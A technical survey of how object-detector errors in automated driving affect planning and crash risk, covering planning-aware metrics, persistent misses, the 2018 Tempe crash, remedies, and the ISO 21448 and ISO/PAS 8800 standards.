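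PKL and mAP usually agree about which detectors are poor, but not about which is best. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, scored every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge both ways. The rank correlation was 0.93 over all entries and only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. The two measures can also move in opposite directions for a single detector, as they did for the lidar detector MEGVII:

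| Scenes | mAP (higher is better) | Median PKL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Rain | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| Night | 0.37 | 0.30 |

MEGVII detected objects less well at night, but its errors changed the plan less. Guo and colleagues suggest that the night scenes contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians, which makes planning easier. At intersections, by contrast, PKL got worse for all three detectors they examined, while mAP hardly changed.

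The night result does not show that MEGVII is safer in the dark. Guo and colleagues report the median over frames to limit the influence of outliers, but the frames that lead to crashes are probably outliers.

### Small changes with large costs

A detection error can change a car's plan greatly without causing harm, or change it only slightly and cause a crash. A car that makes a wide detour round a nonexistent traffic cone loses a little time, but one that shifts slightly to one side because the detector misplaced a real cone may hit it. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, therefore measure how serious an error is by the criteria the planner uses to compare plans.

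Their method applies to planners that give each possible action a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Let a* be the best action given the true objects and a any alternative. If U_true and U_det are the expected utilities given the true objects and the detector's output, the error changes the advantage of a* over a by

Δ(a) = [U_det(a*) − U_det(a)] − [U_true(a*) − U_true(a)].

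The score, called TIP after the paper's title, is the lowest Δ(a) over all the alternatives.

In one of the paper's examples, a car 2 metres wide drives down the middle of a road 6 metres wide. A cone stands near the left edge, but the detector places it about 2 metres further right, in the car's path. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10 and braking hard has −5:

| Position of the cone | Drive on | Brake hard | Advantage of driving on |
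|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| As detected | −10 | −5 | −5 |

The score is −5 − 5 = −10, and the car brakes hard for no reason. If the detector had placed the cone near the right edge instead, the position error would have been about 5 metres and the score would have been zero. Li and Yang call the part of an error that affects the choice "planning-critical" and the rest "planning-invariant".

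They also tested a car travelling at 14 m/s whose detector misses a stationary vehicle ahead. When they limited the car to gentle braking, it needed about 30 metres to stop. PKL rated a miss at 20 metres as worse than one at 30. TIP rated the miss at 30 metres as the worst, because the car could just have stopped from there, while at 20 metres it would have crashed even if it had detected the vehicle. But braking can still make an unavoidable crash less severe. If the car takes about 5 metres to react, braking over the remaining 15 would cut the impact speed from 14 to about 9 m/s, so a metric whose planner ignores impact speed would underrate the closer miss.

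Li and Yang then followed a lidar detector through 15 rounds of training. The benchmark score, NDS, tended to rise throughout, but neither PKL nor TIP, which measure how detection errors affect planning, improved much after the seventh round.

Both measures depend on the planner. Li and Yang warn that scores from different planners are not comparable, so a low score shows only that an error matters little to the planner used in the test.

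### Misses that last

PKL and TIP judge one moment at a time, but a car can usually make up for a pedestrian missed in a single frame. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the person in five given frames in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If each miss is instead followed by another with a probability of 0.9, it is 0.05 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.3%. At ten frames per second, the two cases look like this:

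| | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a miss | 5% | 5% |
| Average length of a gap | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
| Average time between the starts of two gaps | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Five given frames all missed | 0.00003% | 3.3% |

Recall is 95% in both cases, so a test that scores each image separately cannot distinguish them. The persistent case is more realistic for many familiar objects. A person half hidden by a parked car looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so whatever caused the first miss is usually still there.

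Engineers can study such sequences with a perception error model, which replaces the sensors and detector in a driving simulation. The model adds errors to the true list of objects and passes the result to the planner. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) used this method with Apollo, an open-source driving system. The model switched at random between detecting and missing the car ahead, and the researchers varied the share of frames with a detection and the average length of the gaps.

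The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of detections up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much greater effect. Even with few detections, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. In another test, Apollo failed to handle a pedestrian standing in the road even when it received perfect detections.

Errors also occur together on different objects in the same frame. For example, a camera detector may give several cars parked in a row the wrong heading. Simple error models treat each object separately. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) instead train a network to imitate all of a detector's errors in a scene, including false detections. They then search for plausible errors that make a planner choose a path leading to a collision.

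The planned path led to a collision in 3.4% of scenes with typical errors imitating the camera detector BEVFormer, and in 6.2% with the worst errors that the search found. These harmful errors were no larger than the ordinary errors of another detector, DETR3D. The experiment shows that ordinary-looking errors can cause collisions, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because the search picked errors for their effect.

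### From missed frames to a crash rate

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, work out what a detector's miss rate means for one hazard, a stopped car ahead. They consider a lidar detector running at ten frames per second in a car with a top speed of 40 km/h:

1. The tracking software loses the stopped car only after nine missed frames in a row.
2. The car must then fail to brake for about another half second, or five frames, before a crash becomes possible. At least 14 missed frames are therefore necessary.
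3. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If p is the miss rate and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least 14.

On KITTI, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Salay and colleagues used the upper ends of the confidence intervals, 6.7% and 11.0%, which give probabilities of about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 500. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives about 1 in 10,000 approaches. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for almost 90% of this combined probability because the test had only 67 crowded frames, which made the confidence interval wide.

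The paper assumes one such approach every 500 metres, or 80 an hour at 40 km/h. At that rate, the estimate works out to one crash in about 125 hours of driving. If the misses are independent, this is an upper limit on the crash rate, because not every series of 14 misses ends in a crash.

If misses in different frames are not independent, the estimate can be far too low. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is missed in every frame. Those cars alone would add a probability of 1 in 1,000 per approach, ten times the original estimate, while raising the average miss rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

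Oboril and colleagues use a simpler model for the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision:

MTBF = 1 / (λ_p × p_S).

Here λ_p is the number of safety-relevant perception errors per hour, and p_S is the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. For missed vehicles, p_S is estimated at about 0.2 from recordings of German motorway traffic. Human drivers on those motorways have one severe accident in about 130,000 hours. To average 100,000 hours between collisions, an automated car could therefore make only one safety-relevant perception error in 20,000 hours.

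Oboril and colleagues tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of driving data and found three severe misses totaling 17 frames. Counting each frame as an error gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "errors/second") and a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error would give an MTBF of about 2.3 hours. They point out that their model treats one miss of 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames, and they leave the duration of errors to future work. They also note that they tested an academic detector, without the additional sensors of a real automated car.

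Under the model, errors are no more frequent in dangerous situations than elsewhere. If every error occurred in a dangerous situation, the crash rate would be five times as high. Dense traffic could make errors somewhat more frequent in dangerous situations, since it brings cars close together and hides them behind one another.

### Sensors that miss the same objects

Adding a second sensor helps most if it misses different objects. The results of Cao and colleagues on nuScenes, described earlier, make it possible to check this. If the camera and lidar detectors missed objects independently, the share missed by both would be the product of their separate miss rates:

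| Objects | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

Within 10 metres, where a miss leaves the least time to react, both detectors missed the same object nearly twice as often as they would if their misses were independent. This is probably because some objects were hidden from both sensors, since a parked van blocks both light and laser pulses. Strict matching inflates all of these miss rates, as noted earlier, but engineers who multiply the two rates to estimate how often both detectors fail will still overestimate the benefit of the second sensor.

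### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software recorded:

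| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
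| 1.5 | unknown | not moving, partly in the car's path |

The sensors registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, so she was not a missed object in the sense used so far. The software misclassified her and kept changing its classification.

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but it stopped using those positions whenever the class changed. With only one position to work with, it treated her as standing still in another lane. When the class stayed the same for long enough, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car.

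The prediction was still wrong 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 50 metres away. Its software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph can stop in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction then could have let it stop in time.

According to the NTSB, the software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within those limits. Because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres, Uber's engineers had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, during which the software would check the hazard or the operator could take over. This precaution delayed the response to a real person. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to make it less severe.

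The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

Only the changing classifications could be performance-related errors. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a cyclist, and night driving was within the conditions that Uber allowed for its tests. The misclassification was performance-related if the training data included such people at night about as often as they appear on the road, but was caused by distribution shift if the data included none. The NTSB's timeline shows the outputs but not the training data, so it isn't enough to determine the cause.

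The design did not fully account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software gave pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could predict their path from their speed, but only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians. Pedestrians were not unusual on that stretch of road. A count after the crash, on a day with a nearby concert, found 66 in 24 hours. In ISO 21448 terms, this omission is closer to an insufficiency of specification than to a performance insufficiency, and a more accurate classifier would not have removed it.

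Discarding the earlier positions was a fault in tracking and prediction, and it could have been dangerous even with perfect detection. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a pedestrian crossing the road whom the system detected in every frame but sometimes treated as a new object. As the probability of this approached 0.5, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake. In the crash, the delay before braking, the rule against braking only to soften an impact, and the operator's distraction were also separate from the perception system.

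Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). By then the company had changed how the software combined sensor data, used objects' earlier positions and responded to emergencies, so this result does not show the benefit of better classification alone.

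## How the remedies differ

Engineers can respond to a missed pedestrian by changing the detector, its training data, the car's sensors or the conditions in which the car drives. Which change helps depends largely on whether the miss is performance-related or caused by distribution shift. The detector that misses the pedestrian by the parked van has trained on thousands of similar people, so images from another country are unlikely to help it. If a detector has no class for animals, a sharper camera will not help it name the deer.

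| Remedy | Errors on familiar scenes | Errors caused by shift |
|---|---|---|
| Higher resolution | helps with small and distant objects | little effect, unless objects have become smaller |
| Larger model | helps if the old one was too limited | helps mainly through broader pretraining |
| More hard examples | helps if training had too few | no direct effect if the new conditions are still missing |
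| Loss weighting | reduces the costliest errors at the expense of others | no direct effect on conditions with no examples |
| Lower confidence threshold | recovers objects with low-scoring boxes | the same, often with many more false detections |
| Second sensor | helps if it misses different objects | helps if the shift affects only one sensor |
| Wider data collection | little effect | the most direct remedy |
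| Adaptation | little effect | helps with a changed appearance |
| Added classes | no effect, or new confusions | necessary for naming novel objects |
| Limits on driving | help if they lower the speed or exclude hard cases | can exclude the unfamiliar conditions |
| Fallback manoeuvre | helps only if a monitor notices the error | suits lasting conditions that a monitor can recognise |

### Changing the detector, its training or its sensors

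Higher resolution mainly helps with detecting distant objects. Doubling the number of pixels in each direction increases a pedestrian's height in the image from 15 pixels to 30, but the network then has four times as many pixels to process. Higher resolution does not restore the parts of a person that a van hides. A larger model does not reliably fix occlusion either, since the larger YOLOv12 model described earlier did no better than the smaller one when ankles were hidden.

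Extra examples help with cases that are rare in training, such as people on crutches, but they also change how common each case appears to be. The blurred figure described earlier had a 25% chance of being a cyclist in a city with nine pedestrians for every cyclist. If engineers try to fix performance-related errors by adding cyclists until the two classes are equally common in the training data, they create a label shift, and the retrained detector will put that chance at 75%. It will then label such figures as cyclists and be wrong three times out of four on the same streets as before.

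Sometimes engineers want this kind of distortion. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that safety engineers measure risk as how often something happens times how severe it is, while standard training gives every example equal weight and so reflects only frequency. Mistaking a person for road surface is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, but the usual loss function treats the two alike. Engineers can add severity by weighting the loss,

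(1/n) Σ w_i · L_i,

where L_i is the loss on example i and w_i its weight. A weight of 5 has about the same effect as including the example five times.

Loss weighting overlaps with the choice of threshold. Suppose a box has probability p of containing a pedestrian, and training weights errors on pedestrians w times as heavily as errors on background. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the network's score for the box tends towards

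w · p / (w · p + 1 − p).

With w = 19, a box with a 5% chance of containing a pedestrian scores 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the same decisions as a threshold of 0.05 on an unweighted network, the value calculated earlier for a miss 19 times as harmful as a false detection. Engineers who apply the weight and also lower the threshold to 0.05 count the harm twice, and the system keeps boxes with as little as a 0.3% chance of containing a pedestrian.

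A lower threshold needs no retraining and can help with either class of error, but under distribution shift it can produce many false detections. In the night test by Taylor and colleagues, restoring the daytime miss rate produced at least 43 false detections per image. For the deer, a lower threshold may bring back a box wrongly labeled "cyclist", which could still make the car brake.

If a detector causes too many crashes, Salay and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that makes fewer hazardous errors or combining several detectors. The three KITTI training runs described earlier show how much combining detectors might help. On average, a single run missed 8.7% of pedestrians, while all three missed the same 3.8%. Keeping every box from all three would bring the miss rate close to 3.8%, but would also keep every run's false detections. All three networks use the same image, so combining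 them cannot recover information that the camera never recorded.

A different sensor can add such information. Abrecht and colleagues note that some cases, such as a strongly occluded pedestrian, may be impossible to learn from one type of sensor. Lidar supplies its own light, so it also helps when a camera detector fails in the dark. It does not help when a van hides the pedestrian from both sensors.

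### Changing the data, the classes or the driving conditions

For shift, the most direct remedy is to collect data from the conditions that the training set lacks. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, propose doing this in two steps:

1. List the conditions that matter, including weather, road types, objects, differences in how sensors sit on the car and the effects of sensor ageing. Then check that each one appears in the data, and how often.
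2. Look for gaps in the raw data that the list does not cover. For example, a second network can compress the images into a simpler numerical description, which engineers then sample for missing kinds of image.

The first step would reveal missing night images. The second step is meant to find differences that people do not naturally describe in words, such as an unusual distribution of pixel values.

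Some shifts recur after such a collection. Abrecht and colleagues separate changes in the world over time from mismatches that developers introduce through their choice of cameras, image processing or artificial data. Engineers can remove a mismatch by matching the training images to the car's camera, but they have to keep monitoring and updating the detector because new types of vehicle keep appearing on the road. For example, a detector whose training data has no class for electric scooters would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

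Adaptation adjusts a detector to new conditions with few or no new labels. The retraining comparison described earlier indicates how much it could help. For StreamPETR on the small car's cameras, adaptation could in principle recover the 35.4 points of mAP lost to unsuitable training data, but not the 4.8 points lost to the harder view. On familiar scenes, the training data already suits the test, so adaptation can recover almost nothing.

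To add a class for deer, engineers need new pictures of deer and also have to search the old training images for unlabelled ones. Training treats any deer left unlabelled as background, which counteracts what the detector learns from the labelled deer.

Another option is to restrict the car's operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work. If the detector was trained only on daytime images, not driving at night avoids the errors it would make in the dark. Restrictions are less useful for errors in familiar conditions, because excluding every street with parked cars would exclude most city driving. A lower speed limit helps with both kinds of error. In the earlier braking example, the same one-second miss led to a collision at 60 km/h but not at 50 km/h.

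If conditions change during a trip, the car needs a fallback. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) lists leaving the operational design domain and ice on a sensor as situations that require one. At automation level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system must respond, for example by putting the car in a state that reduces the risk. Ice and fog usually last long enough for a monitor to recognise them. When the detector misses a pedestrian for one second, the monitor has little time to recognise the error, and *TRIM*'s false alarms show how often a car would have to stop to catch most such misses.

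### Choosing training images by their predicted errors

Engineers who decide to label more images still have to choose which ones. In September 2026, Nakaya and colleagues tested whether a detector's own internal features could guide that choice. They started with 5% of the candidate images labelled and added another 5% in each of four rounds, retraining the detector every time. One round works as follows:

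1. The current detector processes all unlabelled images. For each box it returns, the method collects the internal features inside and around the box, the class scores, and the box's position and size.
2. A statistical model estimates the probability that the box is correct or has one of the five TIDE errors that involve a box.
3. The method multiplies each error's probability by the weight described earlier, the type's gain in average precision per error, and adds up the results for the image.
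4. It lowers this total if the estimate is unstable or rests on few correct examples, and divides it by the expected labelling effort.
5. It draws the next batch at random, then replaces up to half of it with similar images that have clearly higher priority.

If correcting one localization error is worth four times as much as correcting one background error, an image with one expected localization error ranks above an otherwise similar image with three expected background errors.

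The researchers compared this with five baselines. Random sampling ignores the image content. "External features" picks images that differ most from those already labelled, as judged by a separate network, and "rarity" does the same with the detector's own features. "Entropy" picks images with uncertain scores, and an adapted version of a method called BADGE combines uncertainty with variety. The table gives the mAP averaged over the learning curve from 5% to 25% labelled, using the small detector YOLOv8n:

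| Test | Predicted errors | Random | External features | BADGE | Entropy | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, first run | 13.93 | 13.31 | 13.83 | 12.80 | 12.81 | 12.88 |
| BDD100K, second run | 13.25 | 13.18 | 13.71 | 12.74 | 12.30 | 12.13 |
| COCO, first run | 15.84 | 15.96 | 14.71 | 15.66 | 15.48 | 15.23 |
| COCO, second run | 15.74 | 15.54 | 14.35 | 15.34 | 14.89 | 14.85 |
| BDD100K, longer training | 18.87 | 18.11 | 18.67 | 17.78 | 17.19 | 18.11 |

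Selection by rarity did worse than random sampling in all four main runs. This fits the difference between the two classes of error. Seeking out unusual images is a way to prepare for unfamiliar conditions, but here the test images came from the same datasets as the candidates, so there was little shift to prepare for. In one matched comparison on BDD100K, the images chosen by rarity contained more actual errors, about 86 per image compared with 83, yet led to a mAP 0.31 points lower. (The counts are so high because they include boxes with scores as low as 0.001.)

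The advantage over random sampling is less certain. It ranged from −0.12 to +0.62 points in the main runs, and each method had only one training run per condition. The method also estimated errors using 1,500 labelled images that the baselines did not receive, nearly half as many as one BDD100K round adds. On COCO, it replaced only 4% to 6% of the random images, so it was close to random sampling. With Faster R-CNN, it came last of three methods on BDD100K and first on COCO.

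Internal features clearly helped to identify errors. Averaged over the error types, they improved identification in 15 of 16 conditions, though the benefit varied by type:

| Error type | Conditions in which internal features helped |
|---|---|
| Background | 16 of 16 |
| Duplicate | 16 of 16 |
| Localization | 16 of 16 |
| Classification and localization | 12 of 16 |
| Classification | 2 of 16 |

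These figures measure how well the method recognised each error type, not how much retraining reduced it. The paper's main results give the effect of retraining only as mAP, and they do not show that internal features caused the gain. In the matched comparison on BDD100K, a version that randomly swapped the features between boxes scored 0.095 points higher than the full method.

Since missed objects have no box, Nakaya and colleagues evaluate them separately, through recall and the number of misses. An image in which the detector finds every car but misses the pedestrian can get a low priority. A pedestrian with a box scored 0.01 can count as a correct detection, although a driving system would normally discard that box. For missed pedestrians, engineers need another way to choose images, such as searching for subsets of the data where the detector is known to perform poorly.

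### How ISO 21448 sorts the same errors

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken. Faults such as a failed chip fall under the older ISO 26262 series. In ISO 21448's causal chain, a triggering condition (a specific condition in a driving scenario) activates a functional insufficiency. In a component such as the detector, this produces an output insufficiency, which can contribute to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle.

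A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap or mistake in the description of what the system should do, or a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on what the system can do. In the example of the pedestrian by the van, the triggering condition is a person partly hidden by a parked vehicle, and the performance insufficiency is the detector's poor recall for such people. The output insufficiency is the missing box, and the hazardous behaviour is driving on.

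A detector trained only on daytime images that misses a pedestrian at night also has a performance insufficiency, with darkness as the trigger. ISO therefore puts performance-related errors and errors caused by shift in the same category. The deer case could be an insufficiency of either specification or performance. ISO classes an uncommon road sign missing from the specification as an insufficiency of specification, and a forgotten animal class is much the same. If the specification required the detector to recognise deer but the engineers collected too few images of them, the insufficiency would be one of performance.

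The standard also distinguishes known from unknown scenarios. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, from an automotive standards body, developers must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. "Known" here means known to the engineers, which is different from being common in the training data:

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
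|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | frequent misses of partly hidden pedestrians | a weak slice that nobody has searched for |
| Shifted input | fog, for a detector trained in clear weather | a new type of vehicle that appears after release |

ISO groups its remedies by what engineers change: modifying the system, restricting its function, handing over authority and dealing with foreseeable misuse. Using higher resolution and training on night images to improve a detector both count as modifying the system, so engineers need a separate diagnosis to choose between them.

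### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies this kind of analysis to AI components. It covers their output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, combining topics that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 treat separately. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

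The final ISO draft mainly adds material on data and the period after release. It includes a life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and requirements to verification and maintenance. It also has sections on defining the input space, which relates to distribution shift, and on designing thresholds, which relates to performance. For cars already on the road, it covers data collection, retraining, revalidation, approval and redeployment.

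Renewed validation matters for both classes of error because any retraining can change which pedestrians a detector misses. A repair for night driving, for example, could introduce new misses by day. By February 2026, ISO had marked the document for revision. ISO's planned series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, describes the source of the risk simply as "AI errors".

### Lists of safety concerns

Engineers at Bosch wrote two lists of safety concerns, which Willers and colleagues define as underlying issues that either cause a functional insufficiency or make the system's safety hard to judge. Their 2020 list has nine concerns. Abrecht and colleagues expanded it to 14, grouped under the open world, data preparation, the network, and analysis and evaluation. Neither paper sorts the concerns by performance and shift, so the last column below is an interpretation.

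| Concern in 2020 | Change in the later list | Mainly relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Data does not match the real world | split into limits of specification, insufficient coverage, data biases and domain mismatch | shift |
| Distribution shifts over time | kept | shift |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | kept | both |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | kept | both |
| Unreliable confidence | broadened to uncertainty in general | both |
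| Brittleness | kept | both |
| Test data not separate from training data | kept, as leakage | performance |
| Dependence on label quality | kept | both |
| Metrics that neglect safety | broadened | both |
| (none) | side effects of choices in building the model | performance |
| (none) | mismatch between intention, specification and implementation | both |

Most concerns apply to both classes of error. Rare critical situations, for instance, include scenes that appear twice in the training data, such as people on crutches, and scenes that never appear, such as overturned trucks. Willers and colleagues warn against adding such scenes to the ordinary test set, because its score would then no longer estimate the error rate on the road. A separate test set avoids this, though engineers can't easily know in advance which scenes are rare or critical for the network.

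Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers should start from concerns because very different conditions, which need different remedies, can lead to the same wrong output. The same problem arises inside the detector. *What's in the Black Box?* found that most badly placed boxes come from the classifier.

### One miss in each scheme

An April 2026 risk assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues shows how a scheme can leave out familiar errors. They examined five limitations of neural networks: lack of generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. They rated accidental hazards by severity, exposure and how well a driver could control the situation, following ISO 26262, and deliberate attacks by impact and feasibility, following a cybersecurity standard.

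They rated the risk from lack of generalization as high and recommended data augmentation, OOD detection, uncertainty estimation and retraining. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on accident data. They reserve "lack of generalization" for shifted inputs, so none of the five limitations clearly covers an ordinary missed detection on a familiar street.

The table compares the pedestrian by the van with one whom a detector trained only by day misses at night, assuming that engineers have established both causes:

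| Scheme | Missed by the van in daylight | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Performance or shift | performance-related | caused by shift |
| ISO 21448 | performance insufficiency, triggered by occlusion | performance insufficiency, triggered by darkness |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | output insufficiency | output insufficiency |
| Willers and colleagues | no exact match; brittleness if a slightly different image restores the box | data does not match the real world |
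| Abrecht and colleagues | brittleness, or side effects of choices in building the model | insufficient coverage |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | no clear match | lack of generalization |

A team that classified the daylight miss as a "lack of generalization" might add OOD detection, but even a perfect novelty detector would accept that frame as familiar. Under ISO 21448, engineers can avoid this mistake by recording how often each triggering condition occurs in the training data. If darkness is absent, they should collect night images first. If partly hidden pedestrians are already common, they have more reason to examine the network's design, loss, threshold and sensors.
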